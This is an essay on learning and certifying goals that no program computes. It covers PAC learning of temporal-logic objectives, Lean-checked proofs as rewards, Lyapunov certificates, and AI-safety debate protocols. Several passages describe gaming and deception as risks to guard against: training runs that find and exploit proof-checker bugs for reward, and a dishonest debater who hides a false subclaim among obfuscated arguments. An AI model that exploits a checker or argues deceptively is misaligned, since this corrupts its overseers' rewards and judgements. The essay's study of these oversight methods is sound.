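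An objective can be uniformly continuous without being computable. Suppose an agent goes through a fixed list of programs and says whether each one halts, earning 2^(−n) for a correct answer about the nth program. The first seven answers determine the total to within 1/128, and more answers determine it more closely, so the objective is uniformly continuous. If something supplied the scores, an agent could learn the objective from a bounded number of samples. Without those scores, no program can learn it to every accuracy, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

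Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Yang and colleagues construct a learnable objective that isn't continuous, though they know of no published objective like it. They conjecture that their condition covers most, if not all, learnable objectives that researchers have proposed. It covers, for example, the discounted total from a reward machine.

### Knowing how rare an event can be

The problem at the gate is that the robot doesn't know whether a probability is zero or merely small. An engineer might know that any effect a button can have occurs at least once in 100 presses on average. If a button had an effect, the chance of missing it in 459 presses would be less than 1%, so the robot can treat the button as dead after 459 presses with no effect. With a lower limit of one in a million, the same confidence takes about 4.6 million presses.

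A limit of this kind is enough for any LTL formula. The learner first translates the formula into an automaton, which tracks progress as a reward machine does, and combines the automaton's state with the environment's. If the agent follows a fixed policy that depends only on this combined state, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves and keeps revisiting every state in it. Whether this satisfies the formula depends on which automaton states are in the region. To find the good regions, the learner only needs to know which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. It then maximises the chance of reaching a good region, which is the same kind of problem as the robot's problem of eventually reaching the depot.

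*Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) presents an early algorithm that takes this approach. The algorithm's sample bound grows with the size of the environment, the size of the automaton, and the length of a finite time horizon. It must be given the possible transitions in advance.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) replaces that knowledge with a single number, the *recurrence time* T. Under any policy that fixes how to choose an action in each state, the agent has, with probability at least 1 − ε, visited every state of some inescapable region twice after T steps. A run of T steps therefore usually shows how the agent would behave forever. The algorithm builds a model of the environment from its observations. It treats any action it hasn't tried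 often enough as if it led to certain success, so the policy that looks best is one that tries it. If the algorithm is given T, the number of samples it needs is at most a polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

Perez and colleagues tested it on a small grid in which the agent had to keep returning to two cells while avoiding a trap. The agent could aim only diagonally, and each move took it in one of two directions or left it in place. Including the automaton, the problem had 12 states and four actions, and T was 19. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the theorem requires about 71 million observations of each state-action pair. The run took about 40 minutes, and every policy they saw it produce was optimal, which suggests that far fewer observations would be enough.

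Someone still has to know the value of T. Perez and colleagues prove an upper bound on T from the smallest nonzero transition probability, but the bound can be extremely loose. In their grid, where that probability is 0.2, the bound is about 22 billion steps and the true value is 19. In the gate example, T itself provides the missing information. If p is one in a million, a robot pressing the same button needs about three million presses to have a 95% chance of an effect.

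Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, give a different kind of guarantee, a bound on regret. In each episode, their learner picks the most favourable model that fits its observations and follows the best policy for that model until it reaches the goal or a deadline. Its *regret* is the gap between the best possible success probability and that of its current policy, added up over all episodes. They prove that after K episodes the regret is of order √K, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average gap per episode tends to zero. The user can stop once the bound on that average is small enough.

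This guarantee also assumes a known lower limit on the transition probabilities. In the proof, the limit on episode length depends on that lower limit raised to the power of the number of states. With three states and a lower limit of one in a million, the result is 10^−18, so the guarantee can take an enormous number of steps to become useful.

### Changing the goal

Another solution is to replace the goal with one whose outcome is decided early. *Geometric LTL*, which Michael Littman and others proposed in 2017, gives each "eventually" and "always" a random time limit. Yang and colleagues prove that both this version and a scheme that turns LTL formulas into discounted rewards are PAC-learnable. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that many researchers instead use versions of LTL for finite histories.

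These goals are easier to learn because they leave out part of the original goal. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the depot and the discount factor is 0.9, pressing the right button at our gate is worth about 0.00001. Within an error of 0.01, pressing either button is as good as pressing neither.

Discounting can also favour the wrong policy. Suppose one route always reaches the depot but takes 20 steps, while a shortcut takes two steps but leaves the robot stuck half the time. For the goal "eventually in the depot", the long route is better because it succeeds with probability 1 instead of ½. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the shortcut is worth more, at ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 compared with 0.9^19 ≈ 0.14 for the long route.

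A discount factor above about 0.962 would make the long route score higher again. For any one environment, a factor close enough to 1 gives the right answer, but how close depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. No fixed translation into discounted rewards works for every environment.

### Learning without a deadline

We can also keep the original goal and give up the bound on the number of samples. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that a learner can then approach the best policy for any LTL formula without knowing anything about the transition probabilities. The method translates the formula into a reward and maximises the long-run average reward per step by solving a series of discounted problems whose discount factors get closer and closer to 1.

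Translating a logical goal into rewards requires memory. For example, the goal might be for a car to visit a petrol station exactly once. If rewards depend only on the current move, a car that visits once and then stays at home forever has the same long-run average as a car that never leaves home, because one trip doesn't change an infinite average. A reward machine that counts visits as "none", "one" or "more" can separate the two by giving a reward of 1 per step only while the count is "one". This doesn't contradict the 2021 theorem, because long-run averages have no finite horizon. The learner eventually succeeds, but there is no guarantee of when.

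*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gets a stronger result by guessing the number that earlier algorithms had to be given. In stage k, the learner assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2^k, and it aims to keep both its error and its failure probability at or below 1/2^k. If the rarest transition has a probability of one in a million, the assumption is true from stage 20 onward.

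Only finitely many policies pick one fixed action in each state, and at least one of them is optimal. There is therefore a gap between the best value and the next best among these policies, and once the allowed error is smaller than the gap, a nearly optimal policy of this kind must be optimal. The failure probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. The learner therefore produces only optimal policies from some stage onwards, which completes the proof.

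Palasamudram and colleagues point out that low regret doesn't guarantee that a learner eventually stops making mistakes. A learner that used a useless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the best policy in all the others, would have a regret of at most √K after K episodes, but its mistakes would never end. Their own result does guarantee that the mistakes end, but the final stage depends on the unknown probabilities, so an observer can't tell whether the learner has reached it. The stages can also be very long. With three states, two actions and a random action one step in ten, the proof prescribes more than 10^22 simulations for stage 20.

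Palasamudram and colleagues' learner builds an explicit model of its environment, and they name learning without a model as the next step. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) studies such a method for environments with no region where the agent can stay forever.

### Success in a particular environment

The negative theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every environment, but it doesn't rule out learning in a particular one. If p at the gate is 0.1, the robot has a 99.5% chance of seeing something happen within 50 presses, and a single event is enough to identify the buttons. But the robot can't guarantee beforehand that 50 presses will be enough.

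Palasamudram and colleagues' experiments show that a learner can find an optimal policy long before it can guarantee that the policy is optimal. They tested a practical version of their algorithm on nine standard benchmarks, ten times each. The policies typically reached their final quality at stage 2. In a benchmark about processes that compete for shared resources, the learner's upper and lower bounds on the best achievable value only began to converge around stage 16. The learner had been following an optimal policy long before then, but the researchers could tell only because they knew the right answer. At least one benchmark wasn't a real test, because its best achievable probability is zero, which makes every policy optimal.

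The theorem also concerns agents that have to discover how their environment works. If the transition probabilities are known, a program can calculate the best policy for an LTL formula without running any trials. At the gate, let x be the probability that a robot pressing the right button eventually gets in. Each press works with probability p and otherwise leaves the robot where it started, so x = p + (1 − p)x, and for any p above zero the only solution is x = 1. A program can therefore score this policy without observing an endless history, even though no program can score every history. The answer depends on the model being right. If the button actually never works, the true value is 0, and a thousand test presses would not reveal the mistake.

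## Can checkable evidence replace a goal that cannot be decided?

A *certificate* is evidence that someone can check and that establishes a claim they could not easily decide directly. For example, one line of algebra proves that a robot pressing the right button at the gate will eventually get in, which nobody could learn by watching it fail a thousand times. If an agent can produce certificates, its trainers can score those instead of evaluating the goal directly.

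### Proofs as a training signal

Mathematical proof is the clearest example. In a formal system, a proof is a finite text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check it. But no program can tell in general whether a statement has a proof. In a system that can describe the running of programs and proves nothing false about them, the record of a halting program's run is a proof that it halts, while a program that never halts has no such proof. A program that could always tell whether such a proof exists could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

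Provability is still semidecidable, because a program can go through all texts in order of length, check each one and stop at the first proof. This search is useless in practice, since an alphabet of 100 symbols allows 10^2000 texts of 1,000 characters. A trained policy can do better by guessing which steps are likely to lead to a proof. Bad guesses waste time, but they can't make the checker accept a false statement, because it applies the same rules wherever a proof comes from.

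Most current work uses Lean, a formal language for definitions, statements and proofs. Liu (2026) explains in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that a small program called the kernel checks every step, and that a community library called Mathlib supplies much of undergraduate mathematics and some graduate-level material. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the reward in theorem proving as typically a yes-or-no signal on completed proofs. This signal is enough for the policy gradient, and the kernel provides it even though no program can determine the truth of every statement.

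The checker also has to be able to finish checking the evidence. A proof exists of whether the number of primes below 2^(2^100) is odd or even, since a complete record of the count would be one. But no computer could get through that record, and nobody knows a proof short enough to check.

### How AlphaProof learns

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024 and published its method in *Nature* in November 2025. The main obstacle was a shortage of practice material, because people have written very little mathematics in formal languages. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the developers adapted Gemini, a language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into the formal language Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting training set at 80 million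 formal problems, about 80 for each original.

A translation can be wrong, for example by omitting the condition that a number is positive. This does less harm in training than one might expect, because the wrong version is still a precise statement and proving or disproving it is still good practice.

A second network, the solver, then works on each statement. It proposes steps, and AlphaZero, an algorithm used earlier to learn chess, shogi and Go, searches through sequences of these steps in Lean. Training on the proofs that Lean accepts improves the solver, which can then prove harder statements, and their proofs become new training material.

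AlphaProof also tries to disprove statements, which means proving their negations. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n holds for every n from 0 to 39 but fails at n = 40, where the result is 1,681, or 41 × 41. A system that could only look for proofs would always score zero on this claim and learn nothing from it, but one that also looks for disproofs could find one here. When a problem asks for an answer, such as all the numbers with some property, AlphaProof generates candidate answers and tries to prove or disprove each.

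If a problem is too hard for the solver, every attempt fails and there is no training signal. AlphaProof therefore kept training during the competition. It generated variations of a contest problem, some of them easier than the original, so it could succeed on those first. It ran the same loop on the variations, learning from each proof it found, until it could solve the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither solved the two combinatorics problems. All four solutions earned full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them,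 while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

### From competitions to open problems

Later provers soon surpassed this result. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that on the 2025 Putnam, a difficult undergraduate mathematics competition, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, while AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Provers also began to settle open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus solved several without human help.

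A proof checker doesn't test whether a result is new or interesting. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and another system, Aristotle, formalized them in Lean. Liu notes that one of the problems had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test.

OpenAI's releases later that year differed in how much of their output had certificates. In August 2026, the company published results on ten open problems, all with Lean proofs. On 6 October, it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

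The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A kernel would reject a step with the wrong sign, but in an ordinary manuscript somebody has to notice it. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that lack Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

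### What a formal proof certifies

Lean certifies that a proof establishes its formal statement, but it does not check whether that statement matches the intended claim or whether a paper published alongside the proof is correct.

Both questions came up after OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compares the Lean proof, which is about 230,000 lines long, with the written paper. In one lemma, the written paper claims a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves, so the Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the paper's argument is correct. Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and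 OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Liu records a separate dispute about whether the formal statement captures the informal one.

A larger test came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture first stated in 1859, has consequences for how the primes are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to check by reading.

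A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof and listed four checks:

1. The statement of the hypothesis is the one in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof is exactly Mathlib's statement.
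4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Only the first check depends on people judging what the mathematics means, and they had to read a short definition instead of 17 million lines. The others guard against faults in the software. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. All the checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original could not affect the result. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to turn up in another.

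Similar precautions make sense in training. Running millions of attempts against one checker amounts to searching for its bugs, and an attempt that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a real proof.

### Failure to find a proof

OpenAI's model failed to prove some statements, but these failures don't show whether the statements are true. Each one might be false, or it might have a proof that takes longer to find, or the axioms might not settle it. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would at least show where it tends to fail.

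The same caution applies to looking for mistakes, because even repeated reviews that find none don't show that a work is sound. Liu describes a manuscript in number theory that three AI systems reviewed over 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, a checking agent that Liu presents as one of his group's own systems, then found one, which was enough to show that the manuscript was unsound.

A reward for proofs therefore never credits a false statement, if the checker works and the formal statement is the right one, but it often fails to credit true ones. This can distort an agent's choices. Suppose the tomato owner rewards a controller only if it comes with a proof that it will never flood the bed. A controller that never opens the valve is easy to prove safe. One that waters when its sensor shows dry soil may be just as safe and far better for the tomatoes, but it gets no reward until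 someone proves that it is safe.

Disproofs can be much shorter than the claims they refute. The Jacobian conjecture implies that certain polynomial maps never send two different points to the same place. In July 2026, Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample he had found with Claude. Liu reports that the proof checker Isabelle confirmed it within a day. Checking a counterexample like this only requires calculating a determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place.

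Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved in a given formal system. If ZF is consistent, the 748-state machine described earlier runs forever, but ZF can't prove that it does. ZF also can't prove that the machine halts, as long as it proves nothing false about halting. A prover restricted to ZF would then score zero on both "the machine halts" and "the machine runs forever", however long it trained. Adding "ZF is consistent" as an axiom makes it possible to prove that this machine runs forever, but the stronger system, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency.

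No program can determine, for every statement of the form "program p halts", whether the axioms leave it open, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem. If the axioms leave the statement open, then p never halts, because every program that halts has a proof that it does. Otherwise, a search would eventually find a proof or a disproof. Trainers therefore have to put a time limit on each search, and they should treat a search that runs out of time as "unknown", not as evidence that the statement is false.

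### Certificates for a controller

A proof can also establish that a controller will do something eventually, or always. Suppose x is the difference between the soil's moisture and the level the tomatoes need, and a controller halves it every hour. Writing x′ for the value an hour later,

x′ = 0.5x.

To show that x approaches zero from every starting point, define V(x) = x². This is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and after one step

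V(x′) = (0.5x)² = 0.25x² = ¼V(x).

V falls to a quarter of its previous value at each step, so after n steps it is V(x₀)/4^n, where x₀ is the starting value of x. V therefore approaches zero, and x must do the same, which we can establish without watching the controller forever. A function like V is called a *Lyapunov function*, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who introduced the method in 1892.

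For a goal such as "eventually within one point of the target", it's enough that V is never negative and falls by at least some fixed amount ε at every step outside the target zone. Here V falls by 0.75x², which is more than 0.75 whenever x is more than 1 or less than −1. A start at x = 8 gives V = 64, so the controller must arrive within 64/0.75 steps, or about 85. It takes three, going from 8 to 4, 2 and 1, so a valid certificate can give a very loose bound.

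Finding V by hand is hard for complicated systems, so researchers train a neural network to represent it. Training alternates between a *learner* and a *verifier*. The learner adjusts the network so that V falls by at least ε from each state in a sample. Its loss at a state x can be the larger of 0 and V(x′) − V(x) + ε, which is zero when the condition holds. The verifier searches the whole region for a state where the condition fails. If it finds one, it adds that state to the sample and the learner adjusts the network again. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid.

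Suppose the learner first proposes V(x) = (x − 1)² for our controller. The verifier could return x = 1 as a counterexample, because V rises from 0 there to 0.25 at the next state, x = 0.5. The proposed certificate is wrong, even though the controller is fine. If the loop never finds a certificate, the controller may be unstable, but the network may also be too small or the search may have failed, so, as in theorem proving, the failure isn't a refutation.

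The verifier can't test all of the infinitely many states in a continuous region, but it can test a grid of them if there is a known limit on how quickly the tested quantity changes between grid points. In our example, for x between −8 and 8, the change in V is −0.75x², and its slope is never steeper than 12. On a grid with points 0.05 apart, every state is within 0.025 of a grid point, so the change in V can differ from the value there by at most 12 × 0.025 = 0.3. If V falls by at least 0.75 at every grid point outside the target zone, it falls by at least 0.45 at every state in between. This grid needs only a few hundred points in one dimension, but a six-dimensional grid with the same spacing would need more than 10^15.

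This loop has an advantage over training on proofs because the loss on V has a slope the learner can follow to improve, while a rejected proof usually scores zero, however close it came. If the system's equations are known and differentiable, the learner can also use this loss to adjust the controller so that V falls more reliably. The loss provides a training signal at every sampled state for the goal "eventually reach the target", which never yields a score from an unfinished run.

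### Adding randomness

Now suppose weather adds or removes 2 points of moisture each hour, with equal probability. Then x′ = 0.5x + 2 or 0.5x − 2, and V is no longer certain to fall on every step. From x = 3, the next state is 3.5 or −0.5, and V goes from 9 to either 12.25 or 0.25. The mean of these is 6.25, so V falls by 2.75 on average.

In general, the average fall is 0.75x² − 4, which is at least 2.75 whenever x is at least 3 points from zero. A function that never goes below zero and falls on average by at least a fixed amount ε per step outside a target zone is called a *ranking supermartingale*. Finding one proves that the system reaches the zone with probability 1 and takes at most V(x₀)/ε steps on average, or about 23 from x = 8.

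The system can leave this zone again, for example by moving from 2.9 to 3.45. But the same argument applies after every exit, so the system returns infinitely often with probability 1. Returning infinitely often is an "always eventually" goal, which no finite history could confirm or refute.

In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on neural network controllers for two simulated systems with random disturbances. One was a two-dimensional system, and the other was an inverted pendulum, a pole that tips over unless the controller keeps it upright. A learner and a verifier alternated as described above, with the verifier testing a grid of states. The method produced certificates that the systems would settle with probability 1, and bounds on how long this would take. It assumed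 that a system could not leave the target zone after entering it, which would rule out the zone in our example. Both systems were small, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works for controllers with many sensors.

All these certificates, like the calculation for the robot at the gate, depend on a correct model. If the model assumes a pipe is clear when it is blocked, the soil dries out even though the proof is valid.

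### Debate

Proofs and Lyapunov functions can be checked without help from whoever produced them. For some claims, a judge can evaluate more by letting two opponents question each other. For example, a judge could never count the primes below 2^80 (about 1.2 × 10^24) by testing every number, but a fast method takes only about 2^40 steps, or roughly a trillion, which a powerful computer can manage.

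Debater A states the total number of primes in the range, then how many are in the lower half and how many are in the upper half. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. Debater B chooses which half to dispute, and A splits that half in the same way. After 80 rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. If A's total was wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, so B can dispute a wrong count in every round until the final test exposes the error. If A's total was right and A keeps telling the truth, A's count for the last number will be correct whichever halves B chooses.

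Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI Safety via Debate*, proposed training AI systems to debate like this in front of a human judge, with a reward for winning. They analysed the idea using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose the judge's work can grow only as a polynomial in the length of the question. With evidence from one side, such a judge can verify answers to problems in the class NP, where every "yes" has a short proof. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

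The result holds because problems in PSPACE can be written as games. The claim that a player has a winning strategy takes the form "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a move such that…". Debater A chooses at each "there is", and debater B chooses at each "for every". With 100 choices between two options, there are about 10^30 possible games, but the judge only has to look at the one the debaters play.

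The theorem doesn't extend to undecidable goals, because every problem in PSPACE is decidable. It doesn't help with the primes below 2^(2^100) either, since narrowing that range to one number by repeated halving would take about 10^30 rounds. It also assumes that the debaters can find the best moves, which may take far more computation than any real system has.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses how much computation the honest debater needs. Suppose a careful investigation would settle a question in a million steps, some of which call for human judgement, such as deciding whether a source is reliable. Debater A writes out the result of every step, debater B points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of steps the honest debater needs is polynomial in the length of the investigation, even if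 the dishonest one can use exponentially many.

Replacing the goal with checkable evidence requires a feasible investigation that would settle the question, and an honest debater who can carry it out, including the parts that simulate human judgement. If those judgements are partly random, small changes in their probabilities must also have little effect on the result.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

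In many debates, nobody has a full list of elementary steps. A debater instead breaks the question into smaller claims, the opponent picks one, and the debate continues on that claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the *obfuscated arguments* problem, in which a dishonest debater can choose the smaller claims so that exactly one is false and neither side can feasibly work out which.

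For example, suppose x is the product of two large primes that neither debater knows. Fast tests can show that x is not prime without revealing its factors. A claims that x is prime and supports this with 1,000 smaller claims, each ruling out factors in a certain range. Together, the ranges cover every possible factor up to the square root of x. B knows that one of the smaller claims must be false, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factor that would show which one. If B picks one at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one.

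In a prover-estimator debate, B gives a probability that each claim is true, here perhaps 99.9% for all of them, and doesn't have to find the flaw. A, the prover, then has to pick a claim and argue that B's estimate is too high or too low. If A can't tell the false claim from the true ones either, it can't take advantage of B's uncertainty. When A obfuscates a second time, B's estimate is off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of claims, so with 1,000 claims the error is at most one in a million. In the general version, the debaters earn rewards in every round, not only at the end.

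The guarantee requires the honest argument to be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the estimated probabilities don't change the conclusion. A correct argument that fails if any one of its 1,000 steps fails may not be stable, because small doubts about each step can add up to a large doubt about the whole. The honest debater then needs a more stable argument, which may not exist.

| Protocol | What the honest debater must be able to do | What else must hold |
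|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Find the best moves, however much computation that takes | The judge is right about the final claim |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Carry out a feasible procedure that settles the question | The judge is right about single steps, and small changes in random judgements have little effect |
| Prover-estimator debate | Use about as much computation as the opponent | The true answer has a stable argument |

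### Do debates help judges?

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture. With six pixels picked at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong digit, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

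Later studies used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people argue for opposing answers. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, up from 60% without debate, and language model judges were right 76% of the time, up from 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. This matters for training because debaters can learn to be persuasive from the judge's decisions, without anyone supplying the correct answers.

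The benefit of debate is less clear when the judge already has all the information. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) tested model judges on mathematics, programming and logic as well as reading. On every type of task, debate did better than a single adviser assigned to argue for a random answer. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped reliably only on reading tasks where the text was hidden from the judge, and results on the other tasks were mixed. Much of the gain in the earlier studies may therefore have come from debaters passing on facts the judge lacked rather than from making a difficult argument easier to judge.

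The most recent of these experiments, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), had human judges who already had opinions assess factual claims about COVID-19 after hearing from either one AI adviser or two opposing ones. Debate raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points overall compared with a single adviser. The gain was about 15 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and about 5 for sceptical judges, whose prior beliefs made the claims harder to judge correctly.

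The researchers could measure these gains because they already knew the right answers. Lean rejects an invalid proof however persuasive it sounds, but a human judge might accept an invalid argument, and without an answer key nobody would discover the mistake.

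## Can an agent pursue a goal that no program computes?

Trainers need a goal they can score, but an agent may be able to choose between actions without one. Suppose a robot is standing in front of a button, and its goal has a score of 1 if anyone ever presses the button and 0 otherwise. As long as nobody has pressed it, the final score remains unknown, however long the robot waits. But pressing the button now guarantees a 1, the highest possible score, so the robot should press it.

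Decision theory, the study of rational choice, represents the objective in such cases as a *utility function*. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of the histories that might follow, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. For the button goal, an action's expected utility is its probability of success. To choose well, the agent needs to know which action has the higher expected utility, but it doesn't need to compute the utility of any complete history.

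Many decision theorists don't think the agent has to calculate expected utilities either. Easwaran writes in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that the orthodox view starts with preferences between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy certain conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles in the same order. One condition is that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The utility function can therefore be an observer's description of the agent, not something the agent consults. This makes it easier to see how an agent could have an uncomputable utility function, but it doesn't explain how the agent arrives at the right preferences.

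Lopez-Wild argues in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* that people, animals and existing algorithms are most likely computable agents, meaning that a program could take a description of an event or gamble and return its probability or utility. Whether such an agent can pursue the button goal depends on whether the program must score complete histories or only the options the agent is considering.

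### Why a computable utility function is continuous

Suppose a program computes a utility function U. Given an error tolerance ε and an endless history w, which it reads one event at a time, the program must stop and print a number within ε of U(w).

1. The program stops after finitely many steps, so it has read no further than the first n events of w, for some n.
2. Let v be any other history that begins with the same n events. Given v and the same ε, the program reads the same events, does the same calculation and prints the same number q.
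3. Since q is within ε of both U(w) and U(v), these two utilities differ by at most 2ε.

We can make ε as small as we like, so any two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. This means U is *continuous*, the property behind the earlier result that computable objectives are PAC-learnable.

The button goal fails this test. Let w be the history in which nobody ever presses the button, so U(w) = 0, and let ε be ¼. The program must print a number no greater than ¼ after reading some number n of rounds without a press. Let v be n rounds without a press followed by a press. The program prints the same number for v, but U(v) = 1. So no program can compute this utility function.

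A faster computer wouldn't help, and neither would a device that could solve the halting problem, because the program would still have to answer after reading finitely many rounds. However, a program can print 0 until it reads a round with a press, and then print 1. This makes the utility function *lower semicomputable*, meaning a program can produce lower bounds that rise towards the true value.

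### Values for propositions

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, defends goals that no program computes in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He argues against a view he calls *reductive utility*, in which a possible world is a complete physical description of the universe and a utility function is a program that turns this description into a number. If the agent cares about beauty, the program must be able to detect beauty in an arrangement of particles. Demski would start from the agent's thoughts instead. An agent thinks about propositions such as "it will rain tomorrow", and it only needs to know how likely and how good each one is.

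The *Jeffrey-Bolker framework*, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, works this way. It begins with a collection of propositions. If A and B are in the collection, so are "A and B", "A or B" and "not A". Every proposition that the agent considers possible has a probability P and a value V, which is how good it would be to learn that the proposition is true. If A and B can't both be true, their values must satisfy

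V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

For example, suppose the tomato owner thinks there is a 30% chance of frost and a 10% chance of hail, but never both. If frost has a value of 2 and hail a value of 6, then "frost or hail" has a value of (0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 6) / 0.4 = 3. Actions, such as "I open the valve now", are also propositions, and the agent chooses the one with the highest value.

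Ordinary expected utility satisfies the same equation, with V(A) as the expected utility if A is true. But the framework doesn't derive values from the utilities of complete histories. Under its axioms, no proposition describes everything, because more detail can always be added. Demski concludes that an agent only has to evaluate propositions and update their values consistently as it learns more.

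To see how this works for the button, suppose the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that nobody will ever press it. Otherwise, each round has a 50% chance of bringing the first press. After n rounds without a press, the possibility of a later press has a remaining weight of 0.8/2^n, while "never" still has its full weight of 0.2. The probability of an eventual press is therefore

(0.8/2^n) / (0.8/2^n + 0.2) = 4 / (4 + 2^n).

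Demski's version of the goal is worth 10 if someone presses the button and −10 if nobody ever does. If the probability of an eventual press is p, the expected utility is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10.

| Rounds without a press | Probability of an eventual press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 6.0 |
| 1 | 67% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.0 |
| 3 | 33% | −3.3 |
| 5 | 11% | −7.8 |
| 10 | 0.4% | −9.9 |

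These values are consistent from one round to the next. After three rounds, the chance of a press in the fourth is ⅓ × ½ = ⅙, and a press would raise the value to 10. Otherwise the probability of an eventual press falls to 20%, which gives a value of −6. The average is ⅙ × 10 + ⅚ × (−6), or about −3.3, which matches the table. The robot never has to score an endless history. If it can press the button itself, it will do so immediately, because that guarantees 10.

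A reader of the essay suggested a simpler solution, listing only two outcomes, "pressed" and "never pressed". A table with two entries is computable. Demski replied that the robot can't observe whether anyone will ever press the button, only whether someone presses it on a given day. With the two-entry table, the robot also still has to work out how likely each outcome is.

### When nobody can compute the probabilities

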